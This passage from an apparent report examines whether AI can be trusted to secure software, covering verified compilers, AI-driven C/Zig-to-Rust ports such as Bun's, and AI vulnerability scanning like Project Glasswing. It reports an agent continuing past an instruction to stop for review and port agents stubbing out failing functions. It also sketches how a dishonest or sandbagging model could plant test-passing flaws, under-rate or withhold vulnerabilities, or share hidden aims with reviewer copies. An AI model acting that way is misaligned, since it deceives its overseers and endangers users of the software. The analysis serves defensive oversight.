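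Once the port worked, Wang and colleagues gave AI agents 24 hours of working time to make it produce faster programs. GPT-6 Astra added three new optimisations and proved them correct without human help. Its version cut the running time of 29 test programs by 11.7 per cent compared with the original CompCert, and the main theorem still held. Another model, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, found records of earlier optimisation work and carried on, although it had instructions to stop for review. The theorem held for its version too, so a proof can protect the compiler even when an agent ignores instructions.

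### Several kernels for the same proof

CompCert4Lean and the proofs for Signal and SymCrypt all depend on Lean. If everyone checked them with the same kernel, one bug in it could invalidate them all. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which supposedly independent checks all fail for the same reason.

To reduce this risk, people have written other kernels for Lean. The official one is written in C++. According to the Lean project, the alternatives include nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. Anyone can submit another to a public site called the kernel arena. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them is wrong, and developers can look for the step where they differ. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two kernels can both be wrong, as the official kernel and nanoda were about the false proof of the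 Collatz conjecture.

Writing kernels in different languages helps most with programming slips. If two developers misunderstand the same rule of Lean's logic, both their kernels will have the bug, whatever languages they use. Kernels may also share tools, so a corrupted Rust compiler could affect both nanoda and nanobruijn. A defender would do better to pair one of them with the official kernel. Philipp took this precaution by pairing checkers that depend on different compilers.

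Extra kernels protect better against accidents than against attacks, because a hostile author can look for a bug in each kernel and exploit them all in one proof. That is harder if the author doesn't know which kernels the defender will use.

### Whether two AI models count as two checks

Philipp acknowledges that all his agents came from one model family and almost all were the same model. They worked separately and couldn't see each other's output, but he says this doesn't make their errors independent. He cites a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Those programmers were at least different people, whereas two copies of a model have had exactly the same training.

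For proofs, Philipp's system limits the damage because different kernels and solvers check the two versions. Specifications, the programs that read input, and reviews have no such protection. He suggests using a second model family for one member of each pair. This seems right, and the extra effort is small compared with the harm from a shared blind spot in a specification that everything else depends on.

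Shared aims would be worse than shared errors. If a model aimed to leave a certain kind of flaw in the software it writes, a second copy reviewing the code might recognise the flaw and approve it without any communication between the two. This would be like running Wheeler's test with a T that has the same corruption as A. A model from another developer could be a useful reviewer without being trustworthy in general, as long as it was unlikely to share that aim. But developers train their models on much of the same public text and code, and sometimes on each other's output, so choosing a model from a different developer doesn't guarantee independence.

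Defenders could partly measure how independent two models are by planting known flaws in some code, giving it to both models, and counting how many flaws both miss. If this number is much higher than expected from the models' separate error rates, the second model adds less than it appears to. The test would give little evidence about shared aims, because a model that meant to hide flaws in important systems could still report them in an exercise.

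Another difficulty is that most AI work has no single right answer. Wheeler's method works because an honest build of S can give only one result. Two models asked to write a mail server will produce different programs, and both may be good. Exact comparison is possible only for narrower questions, such as what a program should output for a given input, or whether two specifications are equivalent.

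Using many different AI products on a project doesn't by itself make it safer. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies Thompson's concern to chains of agents. In its example, ChatGPT makes the plan, Claude writes the requirements, Claude Code designs the program and GitHub Copilot writes it, before two other agents review and test the code. The developer approves the design and doesn't read it line by line again, so they still depend on Claude Code when they use what Copilot wrote. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements. When agents work one after another, a flaw can enter at more points, and a reviewer who takes the design as given may approve code that faithfully carries out a bad design. Independence helps when two agents do the same job separately and somebody compares the results.

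Unlike a compiled compiler, the plans and designs in such a chain are readable, so people can inspect any link they doubt. They can also compare an AI's work with something no AI produced. People could check CompCert4Lean against a human-written compiler, and when an AI rewrites an old program, defenders can run the old and new versions side by side and compare them.

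## Rewriting C and Zig programs in Rust

When AI translates an old program into a memory-safe language, nobody has to write a specification from scratch, because the new program should do what the old one does. Engineers usually check this by testing rather than by proving the two programs equivalent. The compiler can check memory safety throughout the new program, whoever wrote it, but almost everything else depends on tests and review, which a dishonest author may be able to get around.

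### Plans for translating old C code

The Great Refactor is a proposal from the Washington think tank IFP for a non-profit that would use AI to rewrite 100 million lines of widely used open-source code in Rust before 2030, on a budget of $100 million. Its main argument is that memory errors account for an estimated 70 per cent of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, and that a rewrite can remove the whole class of errors instead of patching them one at a time. One of IFP's examples is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that exposed data and keys on at least half a million servers and cost an estimated $500 million or more to clean up.

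The 70 per cent figure describes flaws people introduced by accident. An AI that wanted to plant a flaw could choose one from the other 30 per cent. IFP acknowledges that attackers would also turn to other methods, such as tricking people. It points out that the share of Android's vulnerabilities due to memory errors fell from 76 to 24 per cent in six years, but Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, and rewrote little of the old code.

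IFP wants to start with libraries that have few maintainers and good tests, although a library with few maintainers often has poor tests. It wants experts to check the results, and expects human review to take longer than translation. If an expert could review 1,000 lines a day, 100 million lines would take about 450 person-years. Fifty reviewers would need nine years, so in practice they would have to leave most of the code to automatic checks.

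DARPA's programme for the same problem is TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). Older tools can translate C by fixed rules, which avoids having to trust an AI, but they usually produce unsafe Rust, where the compiler's guarantee doesn't apply. An example on kirancodes.me is a C function that swaps two numbers, given their addresses. Nothing in the C code shows how long the numbers will exist or whether the two addresses are the same. C2Rust, one of the older tools, can't work this out, so it keeps the raw addresses and marks the function as unsafe. TRACTOR's researchers hope that language models can infer what the C programmer left unstated.

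### What the Rust compiler guarantees

In Rust, every piece of memory has an owner, and the compiler adds code to free it when the owner is no longer in use. The compiler rejects any program in which a reference might outlive the thing it refers to. It also prevents one part of a program from changing a value while another part holds a reference to it. If a program tries to access the tenth item in a list of nine, it stops instead of reading whatever comes next in memory.

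Researchers at Intel, one of the TRACTOR teams, rely on the guarantee that a Rust program is memory safe if it compiles and neither it nor anything it depends on uses "unsafe" code (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026, *IDEAS for TRACTOR*). Like a proof kernel, the compiler applies the same rules to honest and dishonest authors. But it is far larger than a proof kernel, and it has had bugs that let supposedly safe code break the rules.

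Some programs need unsafe code, for example to call a C library or control hardware. Inside an unsafe block, the author can use raw memory addresses, and the compiler doesn't check that they are valid. An error there can corrupt memory used by any other part of the program. A defender who wants the full guarantee can put the instruction `forbid(unsafe_code)` at the top of the code, which makes the compiler reject every unsafe block in it.

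A program written in safe Rust can still check permissions incorrectly or send private files to a stranger. Debian's *CVE-2026-24910* describes a flaw of this kind in Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun trusted a list of packages by default, and an attacker could make Bun trust a different package by giving that package a name on the list. Bun's programmers wrote it in Zig, but they could have made the same mistake in Rust.

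### The port of Bun

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun from Zig to Rust. Zig, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists many crashes and leaks that this caused in Bun. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the port and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He works for Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in reporting a success.

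The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each common pattern, and tried the method on three files. He then ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. In a typical workflow, one copy wrote some code, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Among other things, they caught code that compiled but freed memory that a C library was still using.

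Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. He puts the cost of the AI at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. The Great Refactor's budget allows a dollar a line, so this cost is unlikely to stop it.

The port added just over a million lines, and Sumner would have had to read more than 90,000 a day to keep up. He read a lot of the code, but he relied mainly on the AI reviewers and on Bun's test suite, which makes over a million checks. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could run on both versions. Before merging the port, he confirmed that every test passed on all supported systems and that none had been skipped.

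The agents sometimes took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to get everything to compile, they replaced functions with errors with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions, and they stopped within a few hours. A test suite is good at catching this kind of cheating, because an empty function fails any test of what it is supposed to do.

The tests are less good at catching subtle differences. By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (faults that the port had introduced) that the tests had missed, all since fixed. One came from an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. In Zig, the line ran in every version of the program. Its Rust equivalent is left out of the release version, along with a necessary step that had been written inside it, so the code worked for developers but failed for users. A dishonest author could exploit the same difference, so defenders should test the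 exact version they intend to release.

Another regression shows the benefit of memory safety. The agents left in a placeholder that made a table of file names too small, which exposed an old counting error they had copied from the Zig code. Rust stopped the program, whereas the Zig version would have written past the end of the table on macOS and Linux.

Prisma, a company that uses Bun, provides some outside evidence of improvement. In one of its tests, the old version's memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds and kept growing in a longer run, while the Rust version's never exceeded about 118 MiB in 4,096 rounds.

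### Flaws reported after the merge

Within two days of the merge, somebody reported that safe code in the new Bun could use memory it had already freed. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* traces the problem to a function that stored the address of a piece of text but not how long the text would exist. The program could free the text and still get a reference to its old memory, which might by now hold something else. The compiler missed this because the function used an unsafe block internally but was not itself marked as unsafe. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), the proposed fix was to add that marking, which warns callers that they have to keep the text in memory themselves.

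Miri, the tool named in the report, runs Rust code and checks for illegal uses of memory. According to Rust's documentation, Miri can show that code is faulty but not that it is safe, because it checks only the runs it is given. So even a clean result from Miri would not restore the guarantee that unsafe code takes away.

*Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026), a changelog entry from the same day, lists fixes for 36 security issues described as reachable. It doesn't specify whether the port introduced them or they were already in the Zig version. Five days later, an AI-generated audit by Bun (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could be replaced with safe code. Its first recommendation was to repair functions that were declared safe but weren't.

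In July, Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of "unsafe", covering about 27,000 lines, or about 4 per cent of the Rust code. Tero Piirainen, a developer who had used Bun for years, argues that with so many unsafe blocks, the port hasn't delivered the memory safety that was supposed to justify it. Piirainen also reports in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that an automated account made about 15,800 commits (recorded changes to the code) in a month, while Sumner made 790.

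Piirainen is right that Bun as a whole isn't memory safe, and Bun also relies on large C and C++ libraries that Rust doesn't check. But the port improves on the Zig version, in which none of the code had this protection. Reviewers also know where to start, because they can find every unsafe block with a text search. They would have to read more than those 27,000 lines, since whether a block is safe often depends on the code around it. An AI that wanted to plant a memory error would still have plenty of places to hide it among the 13,000 unsafe blocks.

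The port also involved a loop like the one Thompson described for compilers. Claude Code, the tool that ran the workflows, is built on Bun, and Sumner says it has used the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this from his own copy of Claude Code, which contained a version of Bun that hadn't been publicly released. So Claude rewrote part of the software through which it works, and other copies of Claude reviewed the result. Nothing suggests that Claude planted anything, but reviewers from the same model would have been a poor safeguard if it had.

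The first stable release of the Rust version came out on 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). Sumner had counted 19 regressions six weeks earlier, so his figure leaves out any that users of the stable release found. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists fixes for another 166 issues in October, but such totals include old bugs as well as new ones, so they don't measure what the port broke.

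### Why passing the tests is not enough

Gergely says in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a port like this needs an extremely robust test suite, so that when the tests pass, "you know it works". This is reasonable advice for a team that trusts its AI, but if the AI may be dishonest, a test suite is a weak specification, because the tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

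Suppose an old program lets people delete a file if they own it or are an administrator. Each account has a number, which can be very large. A faithful translation would be:

```rust
fn may_delete(user: &User, file: &File) -> bool {
    user.is_admin || user.id == file.owner
}
```

A dishonest AI could write this instead:

```rust
fn may_delete(user: &User, file: &File) -> bool {
    user.is_admin || user.id as u32 == file.owner as u32
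}
```

The second version compares only the last 32 binary digits of each number. It contains no unsafe code, and it passes the three obvious tests: an owner can delete the file, an administrator can delete it, and a stranger can't. These tests run every part of the function. But account 4,294,967,301 can delete files that belong to account 5, because the two numbers have the same last 32 binary digits. A million tests with random account numbers would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including such a pair. If a reviewer noticed the flaw, it would look like an ordinary mistake.

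Cheating is even easier if the author can edit the tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports complaints that the Bun team changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that the port skipped or deleted no tests, but that doesn't rule out changes to them. Some changes may be legitimate, such as removing a check that depended on a quirk of Zig. Defenders can keep the original tests where the agents can't alter them and have a person approve each change. They can also keep some tests secret until the translation is finished, though these would probably miss the account-number trick too.

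### Comparing the old program with the new one

Intel's IDEAS, the translation tool that Arvinte and Cornelius describe, gives the language model very little freedom. Ordinary software picks the next function or data structure, collects the relevant C and Rust code, and asks the model for a translation. The model can't run any code or choose what to translate. If its answer contains unsafe code or doesn't compile, the software tries again.

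To check that behaviour hasn't changed, IDEAS replaces one C function with a thin wrapper that calls the Rust translation, leaves the rest in C, and runs the tests. If a test fails, the cause is probably the function just replaced. The wrappers need unsafe code, but IDEAS removes them at the end. For data structures, it converts an item from C to Rust and back and checks that nothing has been lost. The same model writes the conversion and the test, and Arvinte and Cornelius warn that it could write a test that always passes.

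They tried IDEAS on 80 small C projects that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had selected to evaluate TRACTOR. The projects have between 150 and 3,000 lines each and use features of C that often lead to memory errors. The table shows how many translations passed all their tests.

| Model | Without test results | With test results during translation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 |
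| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 |

These are good results, but some of the projects had only a single test. In a larger trial with no tests, IDEAS used Claude Opus 4.6 to translate a command-line program based on libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, from about 112,000 lines of C into safe Rust. This cost about $2,500, at 55 cents for each of some 4,600 pieces. The result compiled without any unsafe code, but several commands crashed immediately. In one place, the translation compared the addresses of two items instead of their contents, and several file operations were placeholders that did nothing.

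A developer using an AI assistant spent about eight hours and $6.50 getting the benchmark script to run and one important command to give exactly the right output. This is encouraging for ordinary errors, which often cause crashes. A deliberate flaw would be designed not to cause crashes, so fixing them would not uncover it.

Many C libraries don't have good tests, so Intel also had Claude Mythos Preview write some, separately from the translation. For 68 of the small projects, its tests covered an average of 88 per cent of the code's branches, at a median cost of $4.20 per project. Translations guided by these tests did as well as those guided by expert tests. Having a separate model write the tests is sensible because the translator then can't weaken them. But even complete branch coverage wouldn't expose the account-number trick, since the dishonest function has the same branches as the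 honest one.

ForCLift (Formally-Verified Compositional Lifting of C to Rust), a university project in the same programme, aims to prove its translations correct. In verified lifting, one tool proposes a translation, and another tries to prove that it gives the same result as the original on every input. "Compositional" means proving small pieces equivalent and then combining the proofs. In the deletion example, the prover would look for a user and a file on which the two versions disagree. Accounts 5 and 4,294,967,301 are such a case, and anyone could confirm it by running both functions. If the translation were faithful, the prover could instead supply a certificate that no such case exists.

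This largely avoids the problem of writing a specification, since the old program serves as one. But a perfect translation also keeps the old program's mistakes. If Bun's flawed list of trusted packages had still been there when the agents ported Bun, they would have had to copy the flaw to prove the two versions equivalent.

Memory errors cause a further difficulty, because they are the one thing the new program is supposed to handle differently. C leaves their effects undefined, so the translation has no correct behaviour to match, and somebody has to decide what it should do instead. If the proof ignored the inputs that cause these errors, a dishonest AI could make the Rust program do anything on those inputs, such as grant the sender access. Requiring the new program to stop with an error in every such case would prevent this.

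### Securing C without rewriting it

Much of this AI labour may be unnecessary. Filip Pizlo's compiler, Fil-C, adds memory-safety checks to existing C and C++ programs, usually with few or no changes to their source code. The compiled program keeps a hidden record of the memory each pointer may access, checks that record whenever it uses the pointer, and stops if the access is not allowed. A garbage collector reclaims memory only when nothing refers to it, so the program cannot use an old pointer to reach memory that now holds something else.

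Fil-C's checks slow programs down by amounts that vary widely, up to a factor of about four in reported cases, and its hidden records and garbage collector use extra memory. The Rust version of Bun, by contrast, is slightly faster than the Zig version. A mail server that is idle most of the time could tolerate a large slowdown, but a busy database might not, and a cheap device might not have enough memory. Peterson and colleagues doubted that even security mechanisms with much less overhead would be widely adopted, so many companies would probably refuse to use Fil-C. The libraries a program uses also have to be compiled with Fil-C, so recompiling only the part that handles data from strangers isn't enough.

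Compiling with Fil-C answers the circularity objection well for memory errors. It contradicts premise 2, that only capable AI can do the hardening at the necessary scale, because a compiler can process 100 million lines without anyone rewriting them. An AI that never touches the source code can't add a wrong permission check to it. People still have to trust Fil-C, but they only have to trust one compiler instead of thousands of translated libraries.

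Fil-C leaves flaws other than memory errors in place, as a faithful Rust translation would. It also turns many attacks into crashes. A crash is much better than an intruder taking control, but it can still shut down a hospital's server. A defender could use Fil-C immediately wherever the slowdown is acceptable, and keep AI translation for programs that need the speed. The original C program, compiled with Fil-C, would also help test the translation, because it stops at exactly the memory errors that the Rust version must not reproduce.

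## Project Glasswing: finding and repairing flaws with AI

Most old code will keep running for years before anyone proves it correct, translates it or recompiles it with Fil-C. Until then, defenders have to find its flaws before attackers do. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to search widely used software for vulnerabilities. OpenAI followed in May with a similar programme, Daybreak. Outsiders can confirm each reported flaw, but not that the models reported every flaw they found.

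### Who can use the models

A model that finds flaws for defenders could also find them for attackers, so both companies restrict access. Glasswing began by giving 12 large companies, including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members.

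OpenAI's Daybreak also requires approval. According to The Hacker News (2026), its software works out realistic ways to attack a program, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes fixes. It launched with three models, the most permissive of which will help authorised testers attack a system. In August, OpenAI introduced two levels of access for approved defenders (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

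Anthropic found another way to limit misuse when it opened Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, to more customers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from people who can give the model instructions directly. Many customers therefore receive only its results, such as a list of flaws with suggested patches. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the model's honesty harder to test because these customers can't question it about code it passed over.

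### What the scans found

After the first month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools* reports similar claims by OpenAI, which says its models have found critical flaws in major browsers and operating systems and written patches for them.

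Companies usually keep such flaws secret until users have had time to install a fix, so outsiders can't check most of these totals. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called it a big problem that Anthropic withholds the details and "just says 'trust us'".

Anthropic publishes more about its own scans of open-source software. Its dashboard, Anthropic (2026), gives these counts for 2 November:

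| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct, unchecked crash or suspected vulnerability. Six outside firms reproduce the candidates they receive, judge how serious each one is, and write a report for the maintainers, the people who look after the software. The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they reviewed. That rate includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainers don't intend to fix. It may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic prioritises the ones that look most serious.

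The firms don't have to trust Claude for this, because a working exploit is easy to check, like the certificates in Philipp's system. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation says a report with a real exploit is "basically job done for an engineer". The engineer should still run the exploit on an isolated machine, since it is attack code from an untrusted author.

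A bug that can be reproduced isn't necessarily a security threat. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends findings that no human has reviewed to open-source projects that sign up. On 5 November it sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one report was completely wrong. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but used the label "vulnerability" much too readily. He also acknowledged that curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

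An earlier trial of the scanner went better. Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, examined 97 findings of high or critical severity. They found that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other reports or known issues, and one was invalid. The findings sent to curl were a harder test of the scanner, because Claude had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity.

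### Flaws that nobody reports

A false report only wastes a maintainer's time, but a sandbagging model could find a real flaw that no one else had found and not report it. The model wouldn't need to keep a record of the flaw, because another copy could find it again. The scan could also do more harm than no scan if people stopped looking for flaws because it reported none.

Nothing in the published results suggests that Mythos has withheld flaws, but curl's experience shows that a scan reporting few flaws proves little. In May, Stenberg reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that a scan with Mythos had found just one. In October, he announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the project was about to fix 22, one of them significant enough to bring the release forward. The five from OSS Scanner came a few weeks later. Some of these flaws may be in code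 written after May, and better models and more searchers may explain the rest. But Stenberg would have received the same kind of report in May if Mythos had been sandbagging.

A model could also hide a serious flaw by reporting it but rating it low. The outside firms have reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and Claude's severity rating presumably influences which they see first. Reviewers will notice if Claude rates too many flaws as serious. By May they had examined 1,752 that it rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for only 62 per cent. They are less likely to notice a dangerous flaw that Claude rated low, because it may wait in the queue for months. Anthropic could reduce this risk by sending the firms a random sample of the low-rated candidates.

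Anthropic makes its own conduct easier to check by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that they match. Anthropic promises in *About this dashboard* (2026) never to remove a hash from this ledger, so it can't quietly rewrite or drop a finding. But the ledger contains only what the model reported, so it offers no protection against a model that withholds a flaw.

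### What a second search can reveal

The best way to check for omissions is to have someone else search the same code. Separate searches do find some of the same flaws. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) quotes the developers of OpenSSH, who have several times seen a researcher independently discover a flaw that AI had already identified. According to the security company VulnCheck, another firm, AISLE, found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

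The amount of overlap can be used to estimate how many flaws are left. Suppose one search finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 are common to both. The first search found 30 of the second's 50, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the flaws, its 60 flaws are 60 per cent of the total:

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the searches found 80 different flaws (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches.

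The method assumes that flaws found in one search are as likely as any others to be found in the second. The table shows what happens in four invented cases. The assumption holds fully in one, and in the other three someone hides flaws or some flaws are harder to find.

| Case | Flaws that exist | First search | Second search | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and honest | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
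| The first hides 20 flaws | 100 | 48 | 50 | 24 | 100 |
| Both hide the same 40 flaws | 140 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Honest, but half the flaws are hard to find | 100 | 50 | 50 | 41 | 61 |

In the second case, the first searcher is dishonest. It hides 20 flaws and reports only 60 per cent of the other 80. The estimate is still right, because the second searcher is equally likely to find any flaw, hidden or not. The second searcher finds about 10 of the 20 hidden flaws, and the defender can tell from the estimate that more flaws remain. So a defender can learn a lot from two searchers even if one is a saboteur.

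If both searchers hide the same 40 flaws, the numbers are the same as in the first case, so the defender expects 20 more flaws when 60 remain. The estimate would still be 20 if they both hid the same 400. Two copies of one model could easily behave this way, and even models from different developers may share blind spots.

The last case shows that honest searchers can mislead a defender too. Each finds 90 per cent of the easy flaws and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Because they find mostly the same easy flaws, the estimated total is only 61. The defender would conclude that about two flaws remained, when there would be 41, nearly all of them hard to find. A very capable attacker would be the most likely to find these, and everyone else would probably miss them.

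It is also hard to decide which reports describe the same flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates. Missing 10 of the 30 matches in the first case would raise the estimate from 100 to 150. Both searchers would also need to examine the same saved version of the code, because Stenberg's team makes about 11 changes to curl every day.

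The comparison would still be worth making despite these problems. Curl is a good candidate because it takes part in both OSS Scanner and Patch the Planet, a repair project within Daybreak. If the two companies' models scanned the same version of curl without access to each other's results, a small overlap in their findings would be a clear warning that many flaws remained, while a large overlap would be only mildly reassuring.

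A proof avoids this uncertainty for the flaws that its specification rules out, even those that every searcher missed or hid. But proving memory safety alone would leave most of curl's flaws. Stenberg calculates that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl so far in 2026, or 17 per cent, far below the 70 per cent that IFP estimates for C and C++ code in general. To rule out the other 67 by proof, someone would have to specify much more of what curl should do, and until then defenders will have to keep searching for such flaws.

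### Checking the repair

When AI also writes the patch, the patch needs its own check. Rerunning the exploit to see whether it fails is not enough, because a bad patch can pass that test. Suppose a program sets aside 256 bytes for a name, and the exploit sends a name of 300 bytes. A correct patch would reject every name longer than 256 bytes, but a dishonest AI could write one that rejects only names longer than 280. The exploit would stop working, but an attacker could still use a name of 270 bytes.

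A careful reviewer would probably notice this, because most patches are short enough to read in full, unlike the million lines of the Bun port. But the reviewer has to understand the surrounding code. The one completely wrong report to curl identified correct code as a flaw. The mistake was presumably honest, but a maintainer who made the recommended change without understanding the code would have created the vulnerability the report described.

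Stenberg says that some of the patches proposed for curl were almost exactly right, but that more often people had to analyse the report and write the fix themselves. The trade magazine POWER reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer who was sceptical at first, has acknowledged that some AI-written patches were good. Ordinary patches can also go wrong. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes a Microsoft security update in April that could make some Windows servers restart repeatedly. Microsoft had to issue further updates to correct it.

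Anthropic requires a person to review and approve every patch from its scanning product, Claude Security. By contrast, Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install AI-written security patches before its engineers finish reviewing and testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

Hurrying makes sense because a released patch shows attackers where the flaw was while many computers still lack the patch. The same news roundup reports Google's finding that at least one group of attackers no longer needs a person to turn a new patch into a working attack. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview produced exploits for recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows within hours, for about $2,000 each. Installing an unreviewed patch may be a reasonable gamble if the flaw is already public and the AI only makes honest mistakes.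 But if the AI may be dishonest, a customer who skips review gives up the main protection against it just when attackers are paying attention.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

Repairs are falling behind reports. On 22 May, according to figures that Openwall (2026) copied from the dashboard, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. That is about 150 new reports and 23 patches a week. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if no more were reported.

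This makes the backlog look somewhat more dangerous than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, and some may be trivial or wrong, as several were at curl. Anthropic has also said it probably misses some patches. But a flaw counts as "patched" once the maintainers release a fix, and many users may not have installed it.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck is more critical of the record. He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in September, and he argues that Glasswing is shifting work onto the maintainers it promised to help. Both the 217 and the dashboard's 629 come from Anthropic, so even the number of repairs is hard to establish. Garrity is right that work is shifting to maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company doesn't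 have enough people to validate what its models find, so OSS Scanner leaves the checking to the projects that sign up.

Many of those people are volunteers. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. Stenberg may reconsider curl's participation if the findings stay so minor. Companies repairing their own code can move faster. Anthropic says customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security. Microsoft released nearly 1,100 fixes in November, compared with about 100 a month the year before. But patching can take months or years for owners of power stations and electricity grids, who often need a planned outage and a regulator's approval first.

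Maintainers could fix only the flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which is sensible against today's criminals but would be a poor defence against a hostile AI. Hackaday reports that about 95,000 vulnerabilities received official identifiers in 2026, but only around 200 are on the US government's list of those known to be exploited. A hostile AI could easily write exploits for thousands of flaws that people haven't found worth the effort.

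Using more AI to review the patches would relieve the maintainers, but it would remove the people who now check the AI's repairs. Funding human reviewers would keep that check in place. Anthropic's new $35 million fund for open-source security provides Claude credits, which buy more AI labour. OpenAI's Patch the Planet comes closer to providing the human help that maintainers lack. OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits run it, working with researchers and maintainers to turn findings into fixes. More than 30 projects have joined, including Go and Python.

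RAND's August paper is about the organisations that run critical infrastructure. RAND attributes the danger to a combination of ageing software, rapidly improving AI, and every sector's dependence on connected systems. It proposes a series of technical meetings, each on a cycle of four to six weeks, at which practitioners would examine what AI code analysis can do, review the results of Glasswing and Daybreak, and write practical guidance for operators who want to start using such analysis. RAND's summary of the paper emphasises speed and coordination and doesn't discuss whether operators can trust the tools.

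Participants in the meetings could agree on a fixed version of some control software, have models from several developers scan it separately, and publish how much the results overlap. They could also have engineers plant flaws in proposed patches and measure how many the reviewers catch. An operator who can install patches only during an annual outage would then have some basis for deciding how much human review to pay for beforehand.

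## AI agents with access to live systems

An engineer can read a patch before anyone installs it, but an AI that monitors or operates a live system acts on it directly. If the AI shuts down the wrong machine or sends private files to a stranger, inspecting its work afterwards is too late to prevent the harm. Safety in these jobs depends on how the AI behaves while it works, and checking its output cannot guarantee good behaviour. Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence about how AIs behave in these jobs. They also led OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend some work on their most capable models, which affects how much AI labour defenders can count on.

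### What an AI defender needs

Suppose someone logs in to a hospital's network with a nurse's stolen password and starts copying patient records. To notice this, an AI defender needs the logs, which record who logged in, from where, and what they opened. To investigate, it needs credentials for the machines involved. To stop the theft, it needs the authority to disable the account or cut a machine off from the network. It may also need permission to patch any flaw the intruder used, so that they can't return the same way. A power company's defender needs the same access and authority, but some of the machines control physical equipment.

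All of this access is dangerous if the AI is dishonest or mistaken. An AI that can isolate any machine can disconnect the wards from the laboratory, and one that can install patches can also install any other software.

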